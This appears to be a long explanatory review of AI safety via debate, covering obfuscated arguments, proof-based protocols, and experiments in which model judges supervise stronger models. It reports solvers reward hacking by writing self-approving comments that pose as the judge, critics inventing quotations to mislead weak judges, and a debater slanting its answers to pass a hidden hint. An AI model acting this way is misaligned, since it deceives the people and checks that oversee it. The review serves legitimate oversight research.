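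By 2020, Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, the only way to find the flaw was to check every step. One reader noticed that in the ball example, the honest debater gave the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, but nobody had tested this systematically, so the evidence that the arguments are so hard to refute comes mostly from the team's own attempts.

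They then wrote out honest arguments for comparison, which didn't look very different. Two of them already had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument expanded. The debaters' largest disagreement about any of the smallest claims was between roughly 100% and 96%. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Such small differences matter over many steps, because if 30 independent steps are each 99% certain, the chance that all of them hold is 74%, but at 96% it is only 29%. In a third honest argument, about icebergs, they thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on one particular step, and would have to go back and rebuild that part.

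An obfuscated argument also differs from the reasons that led a debater to its belief, but an honest argument can too. A physicist may know an answer by intuition and still have to construct a long argument for someone who doesn't share that intuition.

### Why debaters can establish only what they could check

Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have the unlimited computing power that the PSPACE and NEXP results assume. They had hoped that a trained system could use its concepts to find the weak point of an argument far too large to read, but they came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater's computation is limited, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that this debater has the resources to verify. This means that debaters that run in polynomial time can establish only claims in the complexity class MA.

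MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, writes a proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may toss coins to decide what to check. A yes-or-no problem belongs to MA if Arthur's check meets two conditions:

- When the answer is "yes", some proof makes Arthur accept with a probability of at least 2/3.
- When the answer is "no", no proof makes him accept with a probability above 1/3.

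Arthur can make mistakes as rare as he likes by repeating the check with new coin tosses. NP is the special case in which he needs no coins. Neither class requires an opponent. So if Barnes and Christiano are right, debate doesn't have the large advantage over a single written proof that the earlier results suggested.

They reason that the critic's silence counts in an argument's favour only if the critic would have found any flaw. If the critic can only search at random, this holds for two kinds of argument: those short enough to check almost completely, and robust ones, in which many steps would have to be false before the conclusion failed. If a false conclusion required 100 false steps out of 1,024, checking 30 at random would expose at least one about 95% of the time, compared with about 3% if it required only one false step.

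Barnes and Christiano present the limit as part of an analogy and don't prove it, but they think it caused serious trouble in their experiments with people. An expert can often be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step and that would justify the same confidence. The expert's reasoning is short because it uses concepts the expert trusts from experience. Without those concepts, the argument becomes so long that even the expert may miss a mistake in it.

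Debate can still work if the system's concepts match the structure of the argument well enough for it to find the flaw. But the judge has to believe that they match, and the debater may be unable to show it. A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, is meant to avoid this problem for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in probability.

### Writing out the whole argument first

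One reader suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments in language the judge can understand, and read each other's before the debate begins. During the debate, each could quote short passages from the other's text. If the honest debater said a passage was unsupported, the dishonest one would have to point to sentences that supported it.

A member of the team agreed that this would work and said it was close to how debate would probably run in practice. The proposal stops a debater from inventing new steps when its opponent attacks the old ones. But someone has to write and read the whole argument, so the work grows with the argument's length. At 50 words a step, 1,000 steps would fill a short book, and a million steps would take 50 million words. The proposal therefore stays within MA.

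Barnes and Christiano add that a complicated debate is unnecessary if there is enough computing power to check every step. Both debaters can write out their proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read them. This seems practical for moderately long arguments, even if the checker sometimes gets a step wrong. A checker that wrongly rejects one sound step in 1,000 will find fault with 63% of sound 1,000-step arguments, but it will raise only one false alarm per argument on average, which a person can look into. A sound argument with a million steps would raise about a thousand false alarms.

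### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

Another reader proposed that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. This would probably work for RSA-2048, where the honest debater can explain why nobody has found the false step. The team called the proposal the obvious next step but doubted that it would work in general.

An expert who has solved many similar problems may sense that an argument is suspicious. Someone who has done a lot of physics, for example, might feel that one approach will make a problem messy and another will keep it clean, but be unable to justify this to a layperson. Debate is poorly suited to knowledge that comes from seeing patterns instead of reasoning step by step. The dishonest debater can also call a long honest argument suspicious. The judge then also needs a burden of proof for deciding whether an argument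 is suspicious, which is a vaguer question than the original one.

The second debate would help most if the honest debater could show that its opponent should be able to find any flaw that existed. A researcher could test this by planting mistakes in an argument and counting how often the critic found them. If the critic found most of them, its failure to find a flaw elsewhere would be better evidence that there was none. But an obfuscated argument is designed to hide its flaw, so a critic that finds planted mistakes might still miss it.

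Barnes and Christiano saw two other ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find any flaws, or for grounds to trust what a model has learned from data without making it prove each conclusion in a debate.

### A judge who must reject unproved theorems

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in August 2026, used an instruction that puts part of the burden of proof on the arguer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model is trained on rewards assigned by another model, the judge. Reward hacking occurs when the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving at the task.

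The task was to solve mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. A solver wrote a solution, and in some versions a critic then attacked it. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both roles and was trained on both. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The solver began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

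The researchers compared four arrangements:

- **Judge only:** the judge reads the solution without any criticism.
- **One critique:** the critic responds to the solution before the judge rules.
- **Critique and rebuttal:** the solver also answers the critic.
- **Answer checker:** a program compares the final answer with the correct one, which gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve.

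The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver and critic could each reason in private before writing what the judge would see. Critiques and rebuttals had limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. Except in the answer-checker runs, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

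The judge's instructions allowed the solver to use standard definitions and well-known facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof. But if a solution relied on an advanced result, such as a theorem from a paper or a published competition solution, without fully proving it, the judge had to mark the solution incorrect. The judge decided which results counted as advanced. The instructions warned that the solver might cite results that don't exist.

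This rule can conflict with the rest of the instructions, which base the verdict on whether the final answer is correct. If a solver reaches the right answer using a real theorem that it doesn't prove, the judge must still rule against the solver. The researchers measure accuracy only by the final answer, so they would count that verdict as a mistake by the judge. The rule is also one-sided, because it places no similar requirement on the critic.

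### What happened during training

The researchers measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the correct ones:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The solver's reward is 0.80 and the coefficient is 0.49. If the solver learns to get 28 of the 30 wrong solutions accepted, its reward rises to 0.93 and the coefficient falls to about 0.

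*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found this kind of change when the judge had no critic. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts got worse. With a critic, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

The difference between the peaks was modest. On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with one critique and 77.3% with the answer checker, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker. The researchers estimated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warned that this was overconfident because it treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. Lasting accuracy matters more in practice than the peak, since someone without the correct answers wouldn't know when to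 stop training.

With the judge alone, the solver learned to write comments approving its own work as if it were the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began to accept unjustified claims and assumptions.

One problem concerned a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The solver had to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that the secretary had already typed letter 8 of 9. The solver assumed that letter 9 had yet to arrive and that the secretary would type it before any of the others left on the pile. It gave no reason for either assumption, but the judge accepted its wrong answer of 128.

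Critics often succeeded by pointing to a step the solver had skipped. In one problem, the solver derived a lower limit for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic replied that the solver hadn't shown this and that the limit was in fact unreachable, and the judge ruled against the solution. The same tactic failed against a correct solution to a problem about logarithms. The critic said the solver hadn't proved that its two answers were the only ones, but the judge worked through the algebra and found that the solver had. In both cases the judge could follow the mathematics. The solutions were short enough to read in full, so the experiment doesn't test the obfuscated arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano.

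The researchers tried two sets of instructions for the critic. One told it to confirm correct solutions. The other said that if it couldn't find a mistake, it should not call the solution correct, because mistakes are hard to isolate, and should direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. After training, both critics objected to nearly everything, sometimes on trivial points of wording, because the reward favoured any objection that worked.

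In early tests without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge tended to favour longer critiques. Word limits stopped this, but they also make it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle error. A critic that bears the burden of proof has to find the flaw and explain it clearly in 150 words or fewer.

Having the solver write numbered steps, each with a length limit, so that the judge could check them one at a time didn't help either. Accuracy peaked lower than with the judge alone and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

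Letting the solver rebut the critique made no difference with the standard judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Without a rebuttal, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the weakened judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, accuracy came close to the standard judge's level with one critique.

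The researchers also instructed some solvers to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction, and their accuracy eventually peaked at about the usual level. The solvers apparently found it easier to win by solving the problem than by deceiving the judge. A critic instructed to mislead the weakened judge did not change in this way and kept inventing errors.

The researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages of training and saw no clear cycles in which the two kept adapting to each other without settling down. The critic's progress was visible only in roughly the first quarter of training, and the solver's up to about 40% of the way through. Barnes and colleagues had worried about such cycles in cross-examination, but this experiment didn't include cross-examination, so it doesn't settle their concern.

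Nobody separately measured the effect of the rule against unproved theorems. The judge's instructions included it both with and without a critic, so it can't explain the difference between those results. The rule didn't prevent reward hacking when the judge worked without a critic, but hacking might have been worse without the rule. The solver's standard instructions didn't mention the rule, so the solver could learn about it only by losing reward. To find out what the rule does, researchers would have to repeat the training without it and count both the false theorems the judge let through and the correct solutions it rejected for leaving out a proof.

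## Rules of defeat with mathematical guarantees

Placing the burden of proof on either debater can make an honest debater lose. Researchers have since written rules of defeat under which they can prove that the honest debater wins, at least for certain kinds of argument. In these proofs, a verifier with fixed rules replaces the judge, and an oracle replaces human opinion. The verifier can ask the oracle small questions, such as whether a particular study has a methodological flaw, but can't see how the oracle reaches its answers.

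Suppose Alice defends a claim and Bob disputes it. A protocol is **complete** if an honest Alice with a true claim wins with at least some stated probability, whatever Bob does. It is **sound** if an honest Bob keeps Alice's chance of winning with a false claim below some lower probability, whatever she does.

Complexity theorists already had methods that let a weak verifier check a single powerful prover. Those methods need the exact code of the computation, and nobody has the code for human judgment. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the main theorems behind these methods fail when a computation queries a black box. Adding a second prover that competes with the first makes efficient checking possible again.

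### Pointing to one step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's simplest doubly-efficient debate protocol assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out every step of a computation that ends in her answer. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on. The verifier reads only those entries and carries out the step, asking the oracle at most one question. If the result differs from what Alice wrote, she loses. Otherwise, Bob loses.

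In the debate about eight numbers, Alice might defend her false total of 92 with the running totals 7, 19, 37, 51, 60, 71, 86 and 92. Bob points to the fourth total, 51. The fourth number on the list is 13, and 37 + 13 is 50, so Alice loses.

For a computation of T steps, the theorem guarantees that the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, which is not much more than it takes to do the computation once. The verifier's time grows only with log T (about 20 for a million steps) and the length of a question to the oracle. The number of human judgments stays constant. The name "doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the verifier can do their parts quickly.

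Bob never has to guess where the mistake is, because he can repeat the whole computation and compare. Relying on this ability is also the result's main limit, since it restricts the result to arguments that a debater can write out in full and that a person with enormous patience could check line by line. Alice may propose the answer herself, such as a plan with a justification for each part, but the justification has to meet the same conditions.

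### Stating how likely each step is

People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so a realistic oracle gives varying answers. The authors model this as picking a person at random and asking them. Alice then can't simply write down the correct next entry. At each step, the debaters do the following:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is 1, given the entries it depends on.
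2. Each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part of the sum.
3. The next entry is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or aborts it.

For example, if the two numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3, so the next entry is 1 if Alice stated a probability of 0.75. Neither debater can control the result, because the sum is random as long as one of the two numbers is.

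If Bob aborts, the verifier collects human answers to the question at that step and compares them with Alice's probability. Alice loses if the two differ by at least 1/(4d), where d depends on how fragile the computation is. Otherwise Bob loses. If Bob never aborts, Alice wins if the last entry is 1 and loses if it is 0.

In the paper's example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and states that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob aborts, and human raters then judge whether the study has such a flaw. If close enough to three-quarters of them find one, Alice wins the whole debate.

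The theorem requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the oracle's probabilities by up to ε changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kε. An average of 1,000 yes-or-no answers is robust, since an error of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of each answer moves the expected average by at most 0.1 points. Checking whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even is fragile, because if each answer has a 0.1% chance of flipping, the result is wrong about 43% of the time.

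For a K-Lipschitz computation, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. This guarantee isn't higher because the computation only has to give the right answer more than two-thirds of the time, so an honest Alice can lose on the last entry even if no one has found fault with her. If researchers ran 101 independent debates and took the majority, the honest side would win about 98% of the time.

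The number of human judgments depends on K and not on the length of the computation, but it can still be huge. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, so if K is 1, the verifier must detect a gap of 1/600. The stated sample size, 192d² log 100, is then about 20 million answers to one question. The constants in a proof are often larger than necessary, and the computer-checked version uses different ones. But even an ordinary opinion poll would need about 260,000 people to estimate a share near 75% to within 1/600.

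These judgments are needed only in training. When people use the trained system, they trust Alice's answer as long as Bob doesn't object.

### Winning while passing on a hint

Holland and colleagues found that a debater can slant its answers slightly in this protocol without losing, and they also worked out what the debater can do with the slant. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants the judge to suspect that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though the judge hasn't asked about the cause. In the researchers' model, Alice knows a hidden fact Q, which is either +1 or −1. She adds a small amount Δ to every probability she states if Q is +1, and subtracts it if Q is −1.

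If Δ is less than 1/(16d), an honest Bob will almost never find a gap large enough to justify aborting. Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation answers "yes". If that probability is 75%, an Alice who slants her answers wins between 73.8% and 76.3% of the time. The information about Q in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a fixed share of all there is to learn about Q. With K = 1, Δ can be just under 1/2,400, so a hint about Q takes several million steps to become clear. The proof also requires real uncertainty at every step, because Alice has little room to slant when one answer is nearly certain.

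The result concerns a harm that the other theorems don't address. The rule of defeat doesn't restrict what the judge comes to believe during the debate beyond who wins. This harm occurs even though Alice makes no claim that the verifier would reject and the verdicts are about as accurate as before.

Holland and colleagues propose another rule of defeat to deal with this. Bob can challenge Alice for drift, and the verifier then averages the signed gaps between her stated probabilities and the human answers over the last W steps. Gaps in opposite directions cancel, so the average removes most honest error and leaves any steady slant. Alice loses if the average is at least 1/(4d√W). If she slants by 1/(d√W) or more, she wins at most 1 debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 3 in 5. Catching slants smaller than 1/(16d) requires a window longer than 256 steps.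 The verifier needs human answers about every step in the window, which gives up part of the saving that made the protocol attractive.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

When an argument is obfuscated, neither debater can locate the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this case. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses which subclaim to debate next. In the general version, the debaters receive rewards in every round, so the outcome depends on a running score instead of one losing move.

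In the earlier argument with 1,024 steps and one hidden flaw, Bob can give each subclaim a 1,023/1,024 probability of being true, or about 99.9%, instead of guessing where the flaw is. Neither debater could give more accurate estimates. These probabilities already cast doubt on the conclusion because they imply one false subclaim on average. Alice can't pick out the subclaim where Bob's estimate is badly wrong, because she doesn't know which one is false either.

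The proof relies on computational indistinguishability, which means that no practical computation can tell two things apart. Neither debater can tell the true pattern of right and wrong subclaims from a pattern drawn at random using Bob's probabilities. If there are q subclaims and Alice obfuscates again in the next round, Bob's estimate will be off by at most 1/q², or 0.01 when there are ten.

An honest Alice can fail to convince Bob for the same reason. Even if all her subclaims are true, his small doubts about each one can add up until he considers the whole argument unlikely. The protocol therefore needs stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on arbitrarily small changes in the estimated probabilities. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in their summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, that stability is required for usefulness but not for safety. Without it, lying still gives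 no advantage, but an honest Alice, who in effect bears the burden of proof, may be unable to establish a true claim.

The guarantee is also weaker than in doubly-efficient debate. It holds on average over a range of questions, so the debaters may still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. It also ensures only that Bob has a winning reply to each dishonest strategy Alice might use. That reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways, and Bob has to find it through training. Guan and Hou's small models, which failed to learn truthful play, debated under a version of this protocol.

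### Losing for a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns stability into a rule of defeat. Its protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate. Before the debate, everyone agrees on how the answers to subclaims combine into an answer to the main claim. For example, they might agree to believe that a statistical assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

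In each round, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. She loses immediately if her answers don't support the claim she is defending, or if Bob shows that a few wrong answers could overturn her argument. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random and Alice defends her answer to it in the next round. After a set number of rounds, a human judges the last subclaim. Alice loses if her answer differs from the human's, and otherwise Bob loses.

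Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50. If Alice says that 66 of them support the claim and the claim is false, then at least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a false answer.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Wrong answers needed to overturn it | Chance that one random check finds a wrong answer | Sensitivity |
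|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The formal measure is fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, Bob gives every subclaim a weight of zero or more. The weights must add up to at least 1 across any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion. The sensitivity is the smallest total that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, Bob can give each a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

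Bob then picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all of her wrong answers would change it, so the weights of those answers add up to at least 1. If the sensitivity is no more than a limit ρ, Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. He needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which answers are wrong.

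Over d rounds, the chance that Alice loses with a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024. An honest Alice never loses, so a single defeat in repeated debates exposes a false claim. About 3,100 debates would be enough to expose it 95% of the time. By comparison, if each claim had 99 subclaims, checking all of them through five rounds would take about 9.5 billion checks.

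The theorem assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim she presents and can find a breakdown within the limit. Under these assumptions, it covers each question individually rather than an average over many. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning each debater does best by following the protocol honestly whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than it would be if Bob's best reply depended on what Alice was doing.

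They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, reaching the right answer 95% of the time takes at least 0.9ρᵈ judgments, or about 920 in the example. This count includes the judgments Bob predicts for himself as well as those the verifier asks for.

Under the rule that provides this guarantee, Alice can lose while telling the truth. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her claim, she is right, but her argument is too sensitive for any limit below 50. Li and colleagues defend this by saying that people should distrust an argument that depends heavily on individual fuzzy human judgments. That seems reasonable for a survey of papers, but the rule is harder on a mathematical proof, where one false step can ruin the conclusion. A proof with 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, has a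 sensitivity of 1,000.

### Accepting only what has passed enough checks

Some of the same reasoning works without an opponent. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions a single language model about its claim, an arrangement much like consultancy. The person repeatedly chooses a detail to check, and the model supplies the material. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, or if the rounds run out before the passed checks provide enough evidence to accept it. A persuasive explanation does not affect the decision unless it comes with a check.

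Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and the person divides it by q̄ after each pass. They accept the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest acceptable risk of accepting a false claim. The first theorem guarantees that this risk is at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. The second guarantees that the person accepts a true claim with probability at least the product of a × c over the rounds needed, where a is the chance that an honest model gives an adequate reply.

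Suppose the model claims that C is the product of two 20-by-20 matrices, A and B. The person can pick a random column t of zeros and ones and compare A(Bt) with Ct. If C is wrong, the two results differ for at least half of all such columns, so q is 1/2. Zhang and colleagues set δ at 5%, so the evidence must reach 20. They assume that both the model and the person get each round right about 99% of the time. Each pass then roughly doubles the evidence, to 15.5 after four passes and 30.7 after five.

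The person therefore accepts the product after it passes five checks. The risk of accepting a false product is then at most 3.3%, and the chance of accepting a true one is at least 91.1%. A sixth check would reduce the risk further but push the chance of accepting a true product below the paper's 90% target. Multiplying the matrices in full would be an exact test, but Zhang and colleagues assume that a person would do it correctly only 93.8% of the time. The risk of accepting a false product could then be as high as 6.2%, which is above the 5% target.

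This comparison depends on the assumed error rates. The full multiplication also meets both targets when Zhang and colleagues halve its assumed mental load. Nobody has measured whether people are this reliable.

The method also works poorly for claims that one mistake can overturn. If a model says that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, a random check of one requirement has only a 1% chance of finding a single violation. A person who does each check correctly 90% of the time would need 332 passed checks to accept the schedule. The theorem then guarantees almost nothing about accepting a sound schedule, because the person is nearly certain to make at least one mistake. It would be better to check all 100 requirements once.

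In simulations, Zhang and colleagues let a second language model decide, as verifier, which answers to accept, without prescribed checks or a threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32.1% of the wrong first answers from the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25.0% of the right ones. On easier graduate-level science questions, it accepted 14.9% of the wrong answers and 66.9% of the right ones. These results give a reason to want fixed checks when questions are too hard for the verifier, though they don't test the theorems.

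### In what sense the verifier is neutral

The verifier in these protocols answers a small question and never rules on the conclusion. The debaters or a random draw determine which question it gets, and the rules determine who loses once the answer is known. In the caffeine debate, the verifier asks people about one study and compares two numbers, so it would have to give the same verdict whether it was certain that caffeine helps students or certain that it doesn't.

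Part of the decision, however, is made earlier, when someone chooses how subclaims combine and how much sensitivity to allow. A rule that counts all published papers equally may support a different conclusion from one that counts only large trials. The rule may therefore favour one debater's answer from the start, even though it applies to both.

The verifier also relies entirely on the oracle. As Zhang and colleagues observe, the theorems about debate treat human judgments as the definition of a correct answer. Suppose the study Alice left out is sound, but three-quarters of raters wrongly believe it has a flaw. Alice wins by stating a 75% probability of a flaw. If she states 5% because she can see the study is sound, Bob can abort and win. In these theorems, an honest debater is one that accurately predicts human judgment, so its answers are true only when people are right.

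### What the proofs assume about people

A stable argument can survive a mild bias in human judgments, even one that all the raters share. If a computation has K = 1 and gives the right answer two-thirds of the time with perfect judgments, it will still be right more than half the time when every judgment shifts by up to 16 percentage points. With K = 5, the safe shift is only about 3 points.

Other protocols tolerate judge errors less well. Li and colleagues assume that the oracle always gives the same answer. Suppose a human judge errs in one debate in 1,000. Over 3,100 debates, an honest Alice would have about a 96% chance of losing at least once, so a single defeat would no longer show that her claim was false. Asking three people and taking the majority would reduce this chance to about 1% if their errors were independent, but it wouldn't help if all three shared a misconception.

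*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* acknowledges that the oracle will probably be flawed in practice, partly because developers usually train a model to imitate human judgments from a limited sample. The paper leaves open whether its results extend to an oracle that is wrong about some questions.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, places this assumption within a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to the paper, debate could solve outer alignment, the problem of rewarding a system for what its designers actually want, if training explores enough possible strategies, researchers solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, and the human input is good. The protocols in this section mostly address obfuscation, which they solve only for arguments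 that are stable or short enough to write out. They assume good human input.

A debate is meant to shorten a full process of human judgment in which people examine every step. Geoffrey Irving divides the safety question in two. The first question is whether the full process would still be safe if it contained small errors. The second is whether debate training produces a system that behaves like a version of the process with such errors. Irving warns that systematic human bias can make the answer to the first question "no", regardless of training. Theorems about who wins a debate address only the second question.

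Irving's example is using debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research, where people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work. If the raters share that optimism, a debater that accurately predicts their judgments will report that a weak scheme looks sound, and the verifier will confirm it. Irving thinks some protocols might be made robust to certain kinds of systematic error, but he considers this a big issue that needs more work.

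The safety case sketch also limits its conclusion to low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is a disaster and developers can correct errors as they appear by continuing to train the system while people use it. A guarantee that holds only on average suits these settings. A system that answers one question in 1,000 dishonestly may be acceptable if each answer matters little, but not if the one dishonest answer leads to the approval of an unsafe system.

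## How human and model judges apply their instructions

Unlike the verifiers in these proofs, human and model judges sometimes misapply rules, because they work from instructions in ordinary language and have their own opinions. Most debate experiments have measured only how often the judge reaches the right answer, and have not given the judge a rule for when a debater must lose.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) gave debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. Judges did better after a debate than after consultancy, in which one adviser argues to the judge with no opponent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*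 (Kenton et al., 2024) included tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

A debater who can quote from a hidden text gives the judge new facts as well as arguments, so better verdicts in that setting don't show that the judge can tell a sound argument from a faulty one.

### What the judges were told

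In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weak models to judge solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. Jiang and colleagues used difficult multiple-choice questions to compare debate with cooperation. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers people and models judging claims about little-known scientific and technological developments.

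| Study | What the judge is asked to do | Type of instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | "require a concrete failing input to mark the proposer wrong" | Burden of proof on whoever rejects a program |
| Jiang and colleagues | "Rely on logical coherence and self-consistency rather than subject-matter recall" | Standard for comparing arguments |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Say "which statement do you think is correct", with a confidence from 0 to 100 | Vote by opinion |
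| Rahman and colleagues | Call the claim true or false, with a confidence from 0 to 100 and written reasons | Vote by opinion |

Only the first instruction sets a condition for defeat. Jiang and colleagues told judges to prefer derivations to unsupported assertions and to check that definitions and units stayed consistent, but a judge who found a contradiction could still rule for the consultant who made it. The cooperating consultants had the stricter task of listing every conflict between their answers and marking whether "self" or "other" had the stronger argument on each, or whether it was a "tie". This is close to settling a dispute point by point, except that the consultants do it themselves.

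Two earlier projects, OpenAI's 2019 human experiments and the August 2026 training study, also used rules for deciding who loses, but neither measured the rules' separate effects. In the training study, the judge had to reject unproved theorems.

### A critic whose claims the judge can check

In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, a proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic decides for itself whether the solution is right and argues for that view. A weaker model then judges the solution. Neither debater has to defend something it thinks is false, and both can win. In the consultancy version, the proposer argues alone.

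The problems were 976 programming tasks, graded by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and produce the next grid exactly. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the critic had no text to quote that the judge couldn't see.

Simple accuracy would flatter a judge who accepts everything. If 74 of 100 solutions are right, that judge is 74% accurate without doing any work. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two scores. For right solutions, the score is

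F1 = 2 × right ones accepted / (2 × right ones accepted + wrong ones accepted + right ones rejected),

and the score for wrong solutions swaps the roles. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.85 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

| Debater / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate (points) | Correct verdicts that the judge checked, consultancy | Correct verdicts that the judge checked, debate |
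|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs, but chance could explain the small changes in the other two. Much of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. The Gemini judge, for example, accepted a wrong solution in 18.3% of all cases after consultancy and in 8.3% after debate.

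In the pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge did much less checking of its own when it had a critic.

One programming task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected s only when s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and one easy case, then accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct lower limit, the judge worked it out independently, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and found that the program built a tree with a sum of 5.

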